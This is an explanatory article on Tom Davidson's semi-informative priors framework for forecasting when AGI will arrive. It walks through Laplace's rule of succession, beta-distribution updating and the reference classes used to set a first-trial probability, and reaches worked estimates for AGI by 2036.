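# The semi-informative priors framework for forecasting when AGI arrives

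## The question the framework answers and the rule it starts from

The semi-informative priors framework estimates the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist by a certain year from only a few facts: how long people have been trying to build it without success, how much effort they have put in, and how other ambitious technical projects have fared. AGI forecasts usually start instead from the state of artificial intelligence itself, for example by asking researchers for their guesses or by estimating how much computing power AGI would need and when somebody could afford it.

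Tom Davidson set out the framework in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. In this field, "timelines" means forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, funds work on the risks of advanced AI and wanted some idea of when such systems might appear. It published the report on 25 March 2021, but the estimate is Davidson's own. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2024 that it has no institutional view on AI and that its staff often disagree.

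Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. A single system or a collection of narrower systems that together can do these tasks would meet the definition. A program that matched a human accountant but cost a thousand times the accountant's salary would not.

### Why 2036

The framework can give a probability for any year, but Davidson reports most of his results for the end of 2036 so that readers can compare them with an estimate Holden Karnofsky made in May 2016. Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that he put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. He considered that figure moderately robust, but was highly confident only that a really thorough investigation would produce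 an estimate of 1% or more. He wrote that without the 10% claim, AI risk would probably still have been a focus area for Open Philanthropy's funding, but not such a high priority.

The comparison is loose because the two men were forecasting different events. Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and he meant the term to be broader than AGI. AGI would very likely qualify, but so might a system that isn't AGI, such as one that speeds up science enormously but can do little else. So if both estimates rest on the same evidence, the probability of transformative AI by 2036 should be at least about as high as the probability of AGI by then.

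Karnofsky found expert surveys and extrapolated trends of little help, and relied instead on many detailed conversations about recent progress and remaining obstacles, above all with three early-career AI researchers. Davidson wanted to see how far one could get without any evidence of that sort.

### A forecaster cut off since 1956

He frames the question as a thought experiment. Someone goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that most people treat as the start of AI research. Once a year they learn the latest figures for the inputs to the research, such as the number of researchers and the amount of computation used, and whether anyone has built AGI. Every year the answer is no. In 2021, what probability should this person give to AGI being built by some later year?

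The recluse does know some things about the world. Davidson admits the following:

- A serious scientific field set out in 1956 to build AGI, and most relevant experts think the goal feasible in principle.
- Science and engineering have produced many powerful technologies over the last few centuries, and the number of researchers has grown exponentially since about 1950.
- AGI is an ambitious goal and would probably have a massive effect on society.
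- Figures exist for the years of effort, the researchers and the computation so far, along with projections of how they will grow.
- Common sense rules out some forecasts. Success in the 501st year of trying, after 500 years of failure, should look less likely than success in the 51st year after 50.

The framework excludes all evidence about the methods and achievements of AI research. The recluse is not allowed to know what current systems can do, extrapolate their progress, compare them with the brain, or estimate what fraction of the work is finished. This rules out even very modest claims, such as the claim in 2021 that AGI would not arrive before 2023 because the best systems were still some way off. The recluse can use experts' belief that AGI is possible, but not their beliefs about when it will arrive.

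Davidson concedes in a footnote that the thought experiment gives the recluse some knowledge from after 1956. Nobody that year could have known that AI would become a serious field with AGI as a lasting aim, rather than a short-lived fad within computer science. The recluse is assumed to know this, and occasionally some other later fact. Davidson also accepts that the more a reader trusts the excluded evidence, the less weight they will give his result.

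### Priors, updating and trials

Davidson's probabilities are degrees of belief. A figure of 10% describes how confident a reasonable person with this evidence should be, though reasonable people might differ.

A prior is the belief someone holds before a piece of evidence arrives, and updating is revising that belief to fit the evidence. Davidson illustrates this with a red button. An unseen coin toss has determined how the button works. If the coin landed heads, each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound; if it landed tails, the chance is 1%. Before the first press, heads and tails each have a probability of 50%, so the chance of a pop is 40.5%. Suppose the first press makes no sound. Silence had a 20% chance under heads and a 99% chance under tails, so belief in heads should fall from 50% to about 17% (0.20 divided by the sum of 0.20 and 0.99). The chance that the next press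 makes a sound therefore falls to about 14%, even though the button works just as it did before.

The framework applies this logic to AI research. A trial is one unit of effort that might have produced AGI, and for now a trial is a calendar year. Every trial has the same unknown chance of success, *p*. *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide by the research organisation Epoch AI, distinguishes *p*, which is constant in this model, from the forecaster's expectation of *p*, which falls a little with each failure. That expectation is the probability of AGI in the next year.

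The forecaster needs a starting belief about *p*, and Davidson takes his from what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls the outside view, which means forecasting from similar past cases rather than from the details of the case in hand. A builder takes the outside view by estimating the time for a new kitchen from how long the last twenty took. Those twenty kitchens are a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to suggest its odds. Choosing a reference class for AGI is much harder. Adding up the time for the kitchen's plumbing, wiring and tiling would be the inside view. Epoch AI also classifies as inside view a forecast by Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system.

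The word "prior" in the title of Davidson's report means prior to the evidence he excludes. Strictly speaking, his forecast is a posterior, a belief after updating, because it already accounts for more than sixty years of failed attempts to build AGI.

### Laplace's sunrise problem

Davidson first tries the calculation with a starting belief that contains as little information as possible, before he brings in any reference class. He uses a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for a deliberately artificial problem. The problem is to find the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the N days so far.

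Dividing the number of sunrises by the number of days is a naive way to estimate the chance of another sunrise. It gives 100% even after three days, which are too few to justify certainty. For AGI, as Epoch AI points out, the same division gives zero because AGI has not been developed in any year so far. By this method, nobody could ever expect a technology that does not exist yet.

Laplace treated each day as a trial with a constant but unknown chance *p* of a sunrise. To express complete ignorance he spread belief evenly over all values of *p* from 0 to 1, so that a value between 0 and 0.01 is exactly as likely as one between 0.50 and 0.51. The rest is averaging. For any particular *p*, the chance of N sunrises in a row is *p* multiplied by itself N times, and the average of that quantity over all values of *p* is 1/(N + 1). The average chance of N + 1 sunrises in a row is, in the same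 way, 1/(N + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of one more sunrise after N of them:

(N + 1) / (N + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It gives a probability of 4/5 after three sunrises and 101/102 after a hundred, and it never reaches certainty. An easy way to remember the rule is to add two imaginary days to the start of the record, one on which the sun rose and one on which it did not, and then divide the number of sunrises by the number of days. Davidson calls these extra days virtual observations, an idea he traces to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, and the framework uses them as one of its inputs.

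### Sixty-four years without AGI

With AGI the run consists of failures instead of sunrises. Davidson counts from 1956 to 2020, which makes 64 failed trials. (Epoch AI, writing a year later, counts 65.)

As before, every value of *p* starts with equal weight. Each failure then multiplies the weight on each value by 1 − *p*, the chance of failing if that value is the true one, so high values lose weight fastest. After 64 failures, a *p* of 0.1 has only about 0.1% of its original weight relative to values near zero, while a *p* of 0.01 still has about 53%. The weighted average of *p* is then 1/66, so the chance of AGI in the next year is about 1.5%. Counting virtual observations gives the same result, since there is one virtual success among 64 real observations and two virtual ones.

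Going from one year to sixteen takes slightly more care, because each further failure lowers the chance again. The first year fails with a chance of 65/66. If it does, the second year has 65 failures behind it and fails with a chance of 66/67, and so on up to the sixteenth, at 80/81. The chance that all sixteen fail is the product:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

Each denominator cancels the numerator that follows it, so only the first numerator and the last denominator survive. That leaves a chance of about 20% that somebody builds AGI by the end of 2036. (Davidson prints the product with one factor more, ending in 81/82, which brings it to 0.79. At the precision he is working to, the answer is the same.)

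After n failures, Laplace's rule gives a chance of success in the next m trials of m/(n + m + 1). This reaches one half when m equals n + 1, so a run of failures has even odds of lasting about as long again as it already has. After 64 years of failure, the rule gives even odds of AGI within another 65 years, by 2085.

Davidson thinks 20% is too high, mainly because a uniform prior over *p* implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research, and the later years of failure only partly correct for that high starting estimate.

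### Earlier uses and the headline result

Before Davidson, Benja Fallenstein, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Alex Mennen, a student at Berkeley, applied Laplace's reasoning to AGI in *Predicting AGI* (2013). They forecast when people would have a clear idea of how much work remained, rather than when AGI would arrive. Their introduction, quoted in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), describes this as predicting when AI starts taxiing to the runway, not when it takes off. They argued for a Pareto distribution, under which a wait that has lasted 20 years is as likely to end in the next 20 as a wait of 30 years is to end in the next 30. Laplace's rule was one of their justifications, and Davidson notes that his own Laplace calculation approaches their distribution as its trials get shorter.

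The philosopher Toby Ord had also written an article on Laplace's law. It was unpublished when Davidson cited it for its bounds on the growth in the number of AI researchers (3% to 12%). Posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in how to do the most good, had mentioned the law informally.

Davidson replaced Laplace's uniform prior with one based on reference classes, and measured effort in researchers and computation as well as in years. His central estimate, a weighted average over several versions of the calculation, is about an 8% chance that AGI exists by the end of 2036. Other inputs he finds plausible give chances from 1% to 18%. He attributes this wide range to the highly subjective judgements involved in choosing reference classes and relating them to AGI, and he expects others who use the framework to get different numbers.

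## The update rule and its four inputs

Davidson faults Laplace's rule for giving AGI far too high a probability in the first years of research, and for making that probability depend on how long a trial lasts.

The rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within the first ten, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11. The 50% follows from the uniform prior, which makes AGI as likely to arrive in the first year as not. But anyone in 1956 could have known that very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

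Davidson points out that under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is the run of failures so far. Someone who also expected the project to be hard before it began has a second reason for doubt and should assign a lower probability.

The result depends on the length of a trial. If a trial lasts two years instead of one, ten years contain five trials, and the chance of success in that time is 5/6, or 83%. If a trial lasts one month, the chance is 120/121, or 99%. These results differ only because each calculation assumes even odds of success on the first trial, and even odds of AGI within a month is a much stronger assumption than even odds within two years.

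By 2020, though, trial length made little difference to the forecast. Laplace's rule gives a 19.5% chance of AGI by 2036 with two-year trials, 19.8% with yearly trials and 20.0% with monthly ones, because dozens of failures outweigh the starting belief. So the 2036 forecast is too high mainly because the uniform prior is optimistic. The dependence on trial length is more a problem for the justification of the prior, which is supposed to express pure ignorance but expresses a different belief for each trial length.

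### What the forecaster can change

Davidson keeps Laplace's way of learning from failures, but turns four fixed assumptions into inputs that the forecaster chooses:

- The regime start date is the date from which failures count. Failures before it should tell the forecaster very little about the chance of success after it. The Laplace calculation used 1956.
- The trial definition is the choice of what a trial is. It has been a calendar year so far, but it could be a researcher-year (one person's work for a year) or a certain percentage rise in the computation used to develop AI systems.
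- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial, before any failures. Davidson writes it as 1/N, where N is no longer the number of sunrises. Laplace's value is 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes, written v, sets how strongly the estimate resists change as failures accumulate. Laplace's value is 1.

The start date and the trial definition determine how many trials have failed so far and how many remain before the forecast date. Some trial definitions also require data, such as the number of AI researchers in each year. The other two inputs are the forecaster's initial belief and how readily it changes. Davidson calls a full set of choices for the four inputs an update rule. If the forecaster made those choices using common sense and reference classes, the resulting forecast is a semi-informative prior.

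### The beta distribution as a tally

The forecaster needs a starting belief about *p*, the unknown chance of success on each trial, that can favour low values. Davidson uses a beta distribution. This is a family of curves over the values from 0 to 1, and two positive numbers, a and b, fix the shape of each curve. The weight on any value of *p* is proportional to

*p*^(a − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(b − 1)

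When a and b are both 1, the powers are zero and every value gets the same weight, which is Laplace's uniform prior.

Beta distributions are convenient because they are easy to update. A failure multiplies the weight on each value of *p* by 1 − *p*, which changes the formula only by raising b by one. A success multiplies the weight by *p* and raises a by one. So a and b count the successes and failures, including the virtual ones that stand for the forecaster's belief before the first trial. The average value of *p* is the successes' share of the total, a/(a + b). The counts don't have to be whole numbers, so a forecaster can start with half a virtual success.

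At the start, a is the number of virtual successes, v. If v successes are to make up a share of 1/N, there must be vN virtual observations in all, of which v(N − 1) are failures. After n real failures the total is vN + n, and the expected chance of success on the next trial is

v / (vN + n) = 1 / (N + n/v)

In the formula, N is the difficulty the forecaster expected at the outset, and n/v is how much the failures have added to that difficulty. The estimate depends mostly on the starting belief while n/v is small compared with N, and mostly on the failures once n/v is much larger than N.

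Epoch AI illustrates the effect of v, the number of virtual successes, with a first-trial probability of 1/100. After 100 failures, the estimated probability falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson uses one virtual success for most of his work, partly because it makes the math easier to interpret.

### From the next trial to 2036

With v = 1, the next trial succeeds with a chance of 1/(N + n) and fails with a chance of (N + n − 1)/(N + n). If it does fail, there is one more failure to count, and the trial after it fails with a chance of (N + n)/(N + n + 1). The chance that all of the next m trials fail is the product of m such fractions. As with Laplace's rule, each denominator cancels the numerator after it, which leaves

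(N + n − 1) / (N + n + m − 1)

Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success in the next m trials:

m / (N − 1 + n + m)

For trials of a calendar year, Davidson's central first-trial probability is 1/300, which he bases on reference classes such as the record of other ambitious scientific fields. With the same 64 failures and 16 remaining trials as in the Laplace calculation, the forecast is

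16 / (299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379 ≈ 4.2%

Putting N = 2 into the same formula gives 16/(1 + 64 + 16) = 16/81, which is Laplace's 20%. Changing the first-trial probability has removed almost four-fifths of the estimate. (Davidson's overall figure of 8% is higher than 4.2% because he also counts trials in research effort and computation.)

He tested how much each input matters by starting from the Laplace calculation and changing one input at a time.

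| Input changed | Values tried | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Regime start date | 1800 to 2000 | 7% to 43% |
| Trial definition | Calendar year, researcher-year, 1% rise in total researcher-years | 14% to 71% |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 to 1 | 11% to 20% |
| First-trial probability | 1/10,000 to 1/2 | under 0.2% to 20% |

Davidson doesn't trust these numbers as forecasts, since the first three rows all keep the first-trial probability at 1/2. He concludes from the table that the first-trial probability is the input that can lower the forecast the most, and that reasonable people could disagree about it by several orders of magnitude. The ranges for the start date and the trial definition are much narrower when the first-trial probability is realistic.

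### Why a pessimist learns little from failure

Before research begins, n is zero and the chance of success within the first m trials is m/(N − 1 + m). This equals one half when m is N − 1, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 means a median wait of 299 years, or even odds of AGI by 2255. Few people have an intuition about whether 1 in 300 is the right chance for a research field's first year, but they may have an opinion about whether the field is more likely than not to succeed within three centuries. The median wait is exactly N − 1 trials only when v = 1. With half a virtual success, the chance of success within N trials is about 42%.

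After n failures, the median further wait is N − 1 + n. For the forecaster who began at 1/300, that wait was 363 years in 2020, so the date by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving had moved from 2255 to 2383.

Sixty-four years of failure lower the estimate only modestly because a first-trial probability of 1/300 with one virtual success is equivalent to starting with 299 virtual failures. Adding 64 real failures lowers the expected chance for the next year from 1/300 to 1/364, a fall of about 18%. Laplace's forecaster starts with only one virtual failure, so the same 64 years lower the estimate from 1/2 to 1/66.

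Davidson gives the example of a traveller in an unfamiliar country who has seen no rain for ten days. If the traveller had expected rain on half of all days, the estimated chance of rain should drop from 1/2 to 1/12. If the traveller had expected it on one day in fifty, the estimate should only drop from 1/50 to 1/60, because ten dry days are unsurprising in such a dry place. For the same reason, 64 years without AGI are weak evidence to someone who thought from the start that it would take centuries.

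The formula treats virtual and real failures the same way. Someone who starts at 1/10 and then sees ten failures has the same belief about *p* as someone who starts at 1/20 and has seen none, so the two will update identically on later trials.

### Removing the dependence on trial length

A forecaster can avoid the trouble with trial length by first choosing the probability of success over some span of years, then calculating the first-trial probability from it. Davidson's example is a 10% chance of AGI in the first 20 years of effort. With yearly trials, 20/(N − 1 + 20) must equal 1/10, so N − 1 is 180 and the first-trial probability is 1/181. With monthly trials, the span contains 240 trials, so N − 1 is 2,160 and the first-trial probability is 1/2,161.

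The forecasts for 2036 are then

16 / (180 + 64 + 16) = 16/260 for yearly trials

192 / (2,160 + 768 + 192) = 192/3,120 for monthly trials

The probability is 6.2% with either yearly or monthly trials. Going from years to months multiplies N − 1, n and m by twelve, and the factors of twelve cancel. The chance of success in the first ten years also stays the same, at 5.3%, whereas under Laplace's rule it rose from 91% to 99%. When v is not 1, the cancellation is only approximate, but the discrepancy disappears as trials get shorter. Davidson therefore uses trials short enough that shortening them further would not change any of his results.

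Adjusting the first-trial probability can compensate for a change in the definition of a trial only when the forecaster is dividing the same quantity into longer or shorter pieces. It cannot compensate for a switch from calendar years to researcher-years, because the number of AI researchers has grown and counting researcher-years therefore places a far larger share of the trials in recent decades.

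### Why the input is virtual successes

The total number of virtual observations, successes and failures together, would also measure how strongly a belief resists change. Davidson considered using it as the input instead of v. If o stands for the total, then o = vN, and the expected chance on the next trial becomes

1 / (N + Nn/o)

N now appears twice. It sets the starting belief, as before, but it also sets how much difference each failure makes.

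If the number of virtual observations stays fixed, lowering the first-trial probability can unintentionally turn a forecaster from too stubborn to too easily swayed. With 20 virtual observations and a first-trial probability of 1/2, 20 real failures reduce the estimate only to 1/4, a small change after so many failures at what looked like a coin toss. If the first-trial probability is 1/500 instead, the same 20 failures halve the estimate to 1/1,000, even though someone sure that the chance was 1/500 would expect to see 20 failures in a row about 96% of the time.

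With virtual successes as the input, this does not happen. Ten virtual successes and a first-trial probability of 1/2 give the same stubborn forecaster, who goes from 1/2 to 1/4. At 1/500, ten virtual successes take the estimate only from 1/500 to 1/502, so the forecaster is still stubborn. (Davidson prints 1/100 where his formula gives 1/1,000, and 1/503 where it gives 1/502.)

### Where the mathematics comes from

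Statisticians have long used beta distributions to generalise Laplace's rule. The actuaries G. F. Hardy and Lidstone suggested it in 1889 and 1920, according to a history by the statistician I. J. Good, which Urquhart (2005) summarises in *2 problems in the foundations of statistics*. Davidson cites more recent proposals by Raman in 2000 and the philosopher Simon Huttegger in 2017. He knows of no earlier work that treats the start date and the trial definition as adjustable, though he says he searched only briefly.

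Some well-known priors are special cases. The Jeffreys prior has half a virtual success and half a virtual failure. It puts more weight near 0 and 1 than Laplace's does, on the idea that many events are almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. Observed failures outweigh it sooner, but its first-trial probability is still 1/2, and it would have given an 82% chance of AGI within ten years of Dartmouth. The Haldane prior has no virtual observations. After one failure, it gives a zero chance of success in every later trial, the same result as naively dividing successes by trials.

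The most similar rule is one that Carnap called c*, which assigns probabilities before any evidence has come in. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains, Carnap gave the same probability to every possible count of cases with a certain property, then divided each count's probability equally among the arrangements that produce it. Four trials can have from zero to four successes, so each of the five counts gets 1/5. Only one arrangement has no successes, so four failures in a row have a probability of 1/5. A single success could come in any of four positions, so each of those arrangements gets 1/20.

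Laplace's rule gives the same answer for four failures, since 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 = 1/5. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, explains why. If the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability, the probabilities of the counts determine the probability of every sequence, and a uniform prior over *p* also makes every count equally likely. The Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier derived Laplace's rule from equally likely counts in 1799. Their derivation imagines draws from an urn with a finite number of tickets and doesn't require an unknown chance *p*.

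Carnap's rule, c*, differs from Laplace's when there are more than two basic kinds of case. If only one of N kinds of year includes the arrival of AGI, then after n years of failure c* gives a probability of 1/(N + n) that AGI arrives in the next year. This is Davidson's formula with one virtual success. Davidson compares the first-trial probability to what Carnap called logical width, the fraction of possibilities in which a statement is true. In Carnap's system, however, that fraction depends on the language chosen to describe the world, whereas Davidson wants to base the first-trial probability on the record of past projects.

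Carnap accepted rules other than c*. In 1952 he published a range of rules with a parameter λ that sets how fast the estimate approaches the observed frequency, much as v does here. Huttegger discusses this range in an appendix to *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning*, calling it the Johnson–Carnap continuum after Carnap and the logician W. E. Johnson.

### A rule without trials

*A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) removes the dependence on trial length without using reference classes. In the paper's example, two seismologists, Ada and Byron, estimate the chance that a region with no earthquakes in the past decade will have none in the next. Ada counts the decade as one trial and gets 2/3. Byron counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or about 52%. Their answers differ because, before looking at any records, Ada gave a decade without earthquakes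 a chance of 1/2 and Byron gave it 1/11.

Sevilla and Erdil drop trials and treat time as continuous. Events arrive at some unknown average rate, λ, per unit of time (this λ is unrelated to Carnap's). They ask for a starting belief about the rate that stays the same whether the unit is a month or a century. The only one that does so gives each rate a weight proportional to 1/λ. It puts as much weight on rates between 0.01 and 0.1 as on rates between 0.1 and 1, so multiplying every rate by a constant, which is all that a change of units does, has no effect. If S events have occurred in a period of length T, the chance of no event in a further period t is

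(1 + t/T)^(−S)

For AGI, S is zero, so the formula gives a 100% chance that AGI never arrives. This happens because weights proportional to 1/λ add up to infinity, and they still do after updating on a record without any events. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one virtual success, which makes the chance of no event T/(T + t). They support this by showing that Laplace's rule approaches the same expression as its trials get shorter, an argument they credit to Eric Neyman.

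With T = 64 years and t = 16 years, the chance of no AGI by 2036 is 64/80, so the chance of AGI is 20%. The new rule makes Laplace's answer independent of the length of a trial, but no less optimistic. The rule corresponds to setting N − 1 to zero in Davidson's formula, which leaves m/(n + m) and no initial doubt. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when the observation period is much shorter than the forecast period, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the observations are too few to outweigh that reason.

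Sevilla and Erdil also discuss Jonas Moss's proposal to choose one natural unit of time, put a uniform prior on it, and convert that prior to other units. But AI research has no obvious natural unit. They recommend their own rule mainly because it gives a quick answer without difficult choices. Where reference classes are available, they call Davidson's approach "a solid choice", although they would like a more rigorous argument for his number of virtual successes.

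Davidson gives an example of what goes wrong without reference classes. Somebody sees that a new building has stood for a month and guesses that it will stand for about another month. The time-invariant rule gives the same result, with even odds of demolition within the next month. Most buildings last far longer, and a forecaster who considered this would start with a much larger N.

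## Choosing the first-trial probability from reference classes

There is no record of how often projects like AGI succeed in their first year, so Davidson estimates the first-trial probability from past cases that resemble AGI in some respect. His range is 1/1000 to 1/100, and his best single estimate is 1/300. He spent most of his effort building the framework rather than finding data for it, and he calls all his arguments for this input fairly weak. He thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three in either direction, perhaps more.

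For now, we define a trial as a calendar year of sustained AI research, count failures from 1956, and assume one virtual success.

### The procedure

The forecaster starts by listing several reference classes, each based on a feature of AGI that might affect how long it takes to build. They then use whatever data and intuition are available to derive a constraint on the first-trial probability from each class. The constraint can be a lower bound, an upper bound or a point estimate. Finally, the forecaster weighs the constraints by how relevant their classes are and settles on a value or a range.

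Davidson illustrates this with made-up figures. Suppose researchers solve a quarter of all hard computer science problems within 20 years. For AGI to have the same chance, 20/(N − 1 + 20) must equal 1/4, so N − 1 is 60 and the first-trial probability is 1/61. Suppose also that technologies that automate a wide range of tasks arrive less than once a century. AGI is only one such technology, so its chance in any year should be below 1/100. Finally, suppose that more than 5% of scientific fields reach their ambitious goals within 50 years, which implies a first-trial probability above about 1/950. Someone who sees AGI as many hard computing problems rather than one might give less weight to the 1/61 figure and end up between 1/1000 and 1/100.

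Davidson reaches this same range with his real evidence. The match may be a coincidence, but he says he sometimes works backwards from a forecast that seems reasonable to the inputs that would produce it. So the range probably depends a good deal on which forecasts seem reasonable to him.

Davidson would prefer a reference class that has good data and closely resembles AGI, but he found none. He chose his four classes because he could get a somewhat meaningful constraint from each, not because they were the most relevant. He hopes that several weak arguments together can narrow the range of probabilities even if no single one can. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, his summary of the work, he adds that he wanted some classes that suggest high probabilities and some that suggest low ones. However, weak arguments support one another best when their errors are independent, and the same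 person judged all four classes.

### Technologies that a scientific field is trying to build

The class to which Davidson gives the most weight consists of technologies that a serious STEM field has openly set out to build, and that are ambitious but feasible. He calls a technology feasible if a large proportion of experts think it will eventually be possible and a reasonable proportion think it may be possible within decades. He cites surveys of AI researchers as evidence that AGI qualifies. About forty organisations were working on AGI according to a 2017 count, and DeepMind spent $483 million on its roughly 700 employees in 2018.

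Ideally he would have measured how often such fields succeed. Instead, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to his report, lists some of the great successes of science and engineering.

| Milestone | Period | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Atom bomb, starting before anyone knew of the strong nuclear force | 1930–1945 | 15 |
| The relationship between DNA, RNA and proteins | 1927–1957 | 30 |
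| Most of the classes of antibiotics in use today | 1900–1962 | 62 |
| Moon landing and jumbo jet, starting before powered flight | 1900–1969 | 69 |
| Three billion internet users, starting from the first general-purpose digital computer | 1945–2015 | 70 |
| The standard model of particle physics | 1895–1970 | 75 |
| Electrification of the US and Britain | 1880–1960 | 80 |
| Mendeleev's periodic table, starting from Lavoisier's list of elements | 1789–1871 | 82 |
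| Rapid reading, synthesis and editing of DNA | 1927–2020 | 93 |
| Solar power at 2.6% of the world's electricity, starting from the first panel | 1881–2017 | 136 |
| Steam engines at 80% of US power, starting from the first commercial engine | 1712–1860 | 148 |

The median is 75 years and the mean is 78. If AGI took about as long, the first-trial probability would be between 1/100 and 1/50. Davidson uses 1/50 as his optimistic estimate, for someone who thinks AGI resembles the faster items on the list. A first-trial probability of 1/50 gives roughly even odds of success within 50 years.

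The list doesn't fit the class very well. The class is for goals that a field was explicitly trying to reach, but no physicist in 1895 was trying to find the standard model, and nobody in 1945 was trying to get three billion people online. The entries for solar power and steam measure how widely people adopted an invention, not how long it took to make one. The durations also depend on the end points, which Davidson chose in hindsight. The flight entry lasts 69 years because it ends with the Moon landing, but it would last three years if it ended with the Wright brothers' flight in 1903.

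His lower bound comes from a different argument. Since science has achieved so much within a century, he considers it overconfident to give a serious field less than a 3% chance of reaching a central aim in 100 years of sustained effort, or 1% in 30 years. Nobody had tried systematically to build AGI before 1956, and the human brain proves that general intelligence can exist, though perhaps only in biological form. Both percentages correspond to a first-trial probability of about 1/3000. The supplement recommends a value above 1/3000, and probably above 1/1000. In Davidson's summary the lower bound is 1/1000, because he now wants at least a 5% chance within the first 50 years. He based both versions of the bound on how much doubt he finds reasonable, not on the dates in the list.

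### Correcting for the failures that the list leaves out

Davidson's conservative estimate for this class is 1/300, which is also his central estimate overall. He goes below 1/100 for several reasons. AGI may be more ambitious than anything on the list. It might also come as thousands of separate systems, each for a narrow task, and covering every human task that way could take more than a century and several breakthroughs. Researchers may also be less likely to reach a goal they set in advance than to find something valuable by exploring, so AI research might produce something transformative that isn't AGI, although Davidson's definition is broad enough to include any collection of systems with the right abilities.

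Selection bias is the most serious of these problems. Davidson put projects on the list because they had succeeded and left out many that failed. For someone setting odds in 1956, AGI could just as well have belonged with the failures. To correct for this bias, he lowers the first-trial probability by a factor of three, which gives a 25% chance of AGI in the first 100 years. He says this feels roughly right for a conservative view.

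This correction makes an assumption about how many projects the list leaves out. Nine of the eleven milestones took less than a century. If the true success rate within a century were 25%, those nine successes would have come from about 36 projects, so the list would be missing about 25 that failed or took longer. The actual number missing may be close to that, or it may be in the hundreds. Davidson didn't count them, and he leaves for future work a survey of how often scientific fields achieve their central aims.

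He offers two reasons to think the bias is smaller than it looks. A trial requires a year of sustained effort by a serious field, and researchers tend to abandon hopeless projects, so a long series of trials is a sign that the work is promising. Experts also regard AGI as feasible, as they presumably regarded many of the projects that succeeded. In the supplement, he claims only that these points address the bias "to a small extent", which seems fair. Researchers can keep a field going because it produces other useful things, even if they don't achieve its original aim. Expert confidence would be better evidence if somebody had checked how often experts were equally confident about projects that failed.

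### Technologies under development in 2020

If a forecaster assigns AGI a certain probability because a scientific field is trying to build it, they should do the same for other technologies that a field is trying to build. Davidson uses his second reference class to check what happens when a forecaster applies the method to all of them. If the method predicts far more breakthroughs per decade than actually occur, the first-trial probability is too high.

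He supposes that STEM fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020. If he expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a ten-year period, the upper bound on the first-trial probability is 1/100, and if he expects fewer than 0.25, it is 1/300. These bounds follow if each technology has already gone about a century without success. A first-trial probability of 1/100 then gives each one a chance of 10/(99 + 100 + 10), or 4.8%, of arriving in the next decade, so the expected number of arrivals among the ten is 0.48. With 1/300, it is 0.24.

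The result depends heavily on the assumption that there are ten such technologies. With the same century of failures and a limit of 0.5 arrivals, twenty technologies would lower the bound from 1/100 to about 1/290. With only five, even Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2 would stay within the limit. There is no agreed list of transformative technologies under development, and the technologies on any such list would not all be equally hard to develop.

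Davidson considers this class highly relevant in principle, since nobody should trust a method that makes unrealistic predictions elsewhere. But he has very little confidence in the precise numbers and is unsure what a fuller analysis would suggest. He concludes only that values above 1/100 might have implausible consequences and says he has no good argument against lower ones, so the 1/300 bound has little support.

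### Would the method predict the philosopher's stone?

A related objection is that the framework gives too much probability to "crazy" events. People have long awaited the Messiah and searched for the philosopher's stone, and neither has appeared. A rule whose probabilities never reach zero must still give each some chance of appearing next year.

Davidson replies that such events call for different inputs. AGI gets a moderate first-trial probability because it is a central aim of a serious scientific field, which the philosopher's stone is not. The search for the stone also began much earlier, so there are many more failures to count. A forecaster should also put more weight on the stone being impossible, since most experts think AGI is possible and humans show that general intelligence is possible. Finally, the resources going into AI are growing quickly, while hardly anyone still works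 on alchemy.

Some events also have obvious precursors. People would see signs of a large civilisation on Mars long before it existed, so a forecast that ignores the absence of those signs is not very useful. Davidson suggests instead using the framework to predict when the signs will appear.

This reply depends heavily on the first-trial probability. If a forecaster gave the philosopher's stone the same 1/300 as AGI but counted a thousand years of failure, the chance of finding it by 2036 would be 16/(299 + 1,000 + 16), or 1.2%, which is still absurdly high. The forecaster can lower it by reducing the first-trial probability or by giving more weight to the possibility that the stone can't be found, and everyone agrees that this is right for the stone. The reply shows that sensible inputs give sensible forecasts, but it can't show which inputs are sensible for AGI, where people disagree.

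### Developments that transformed work and society

Many people doubt that AGI will come soon because its effects would be so large. Davidson quantifies this doubt by asking how often a technology transforms work and society. AGI would be one of several possible developments of this kind, so its chance of arriving in a given year should be lower than the chance that at least one of them arrives.

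Davidson suggests two past cases of transformative developments: the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Two cases in about 10,000 years would give a first-trial probability of 1/5000, which would make AGI by 2036 very unlikely. But technology improves much faster now than in the ancient world, so he assumes that the chance of a transformative development in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. A year in which technology improves by 2% is twice as likely to bring one as a year in which it improves by 1%.

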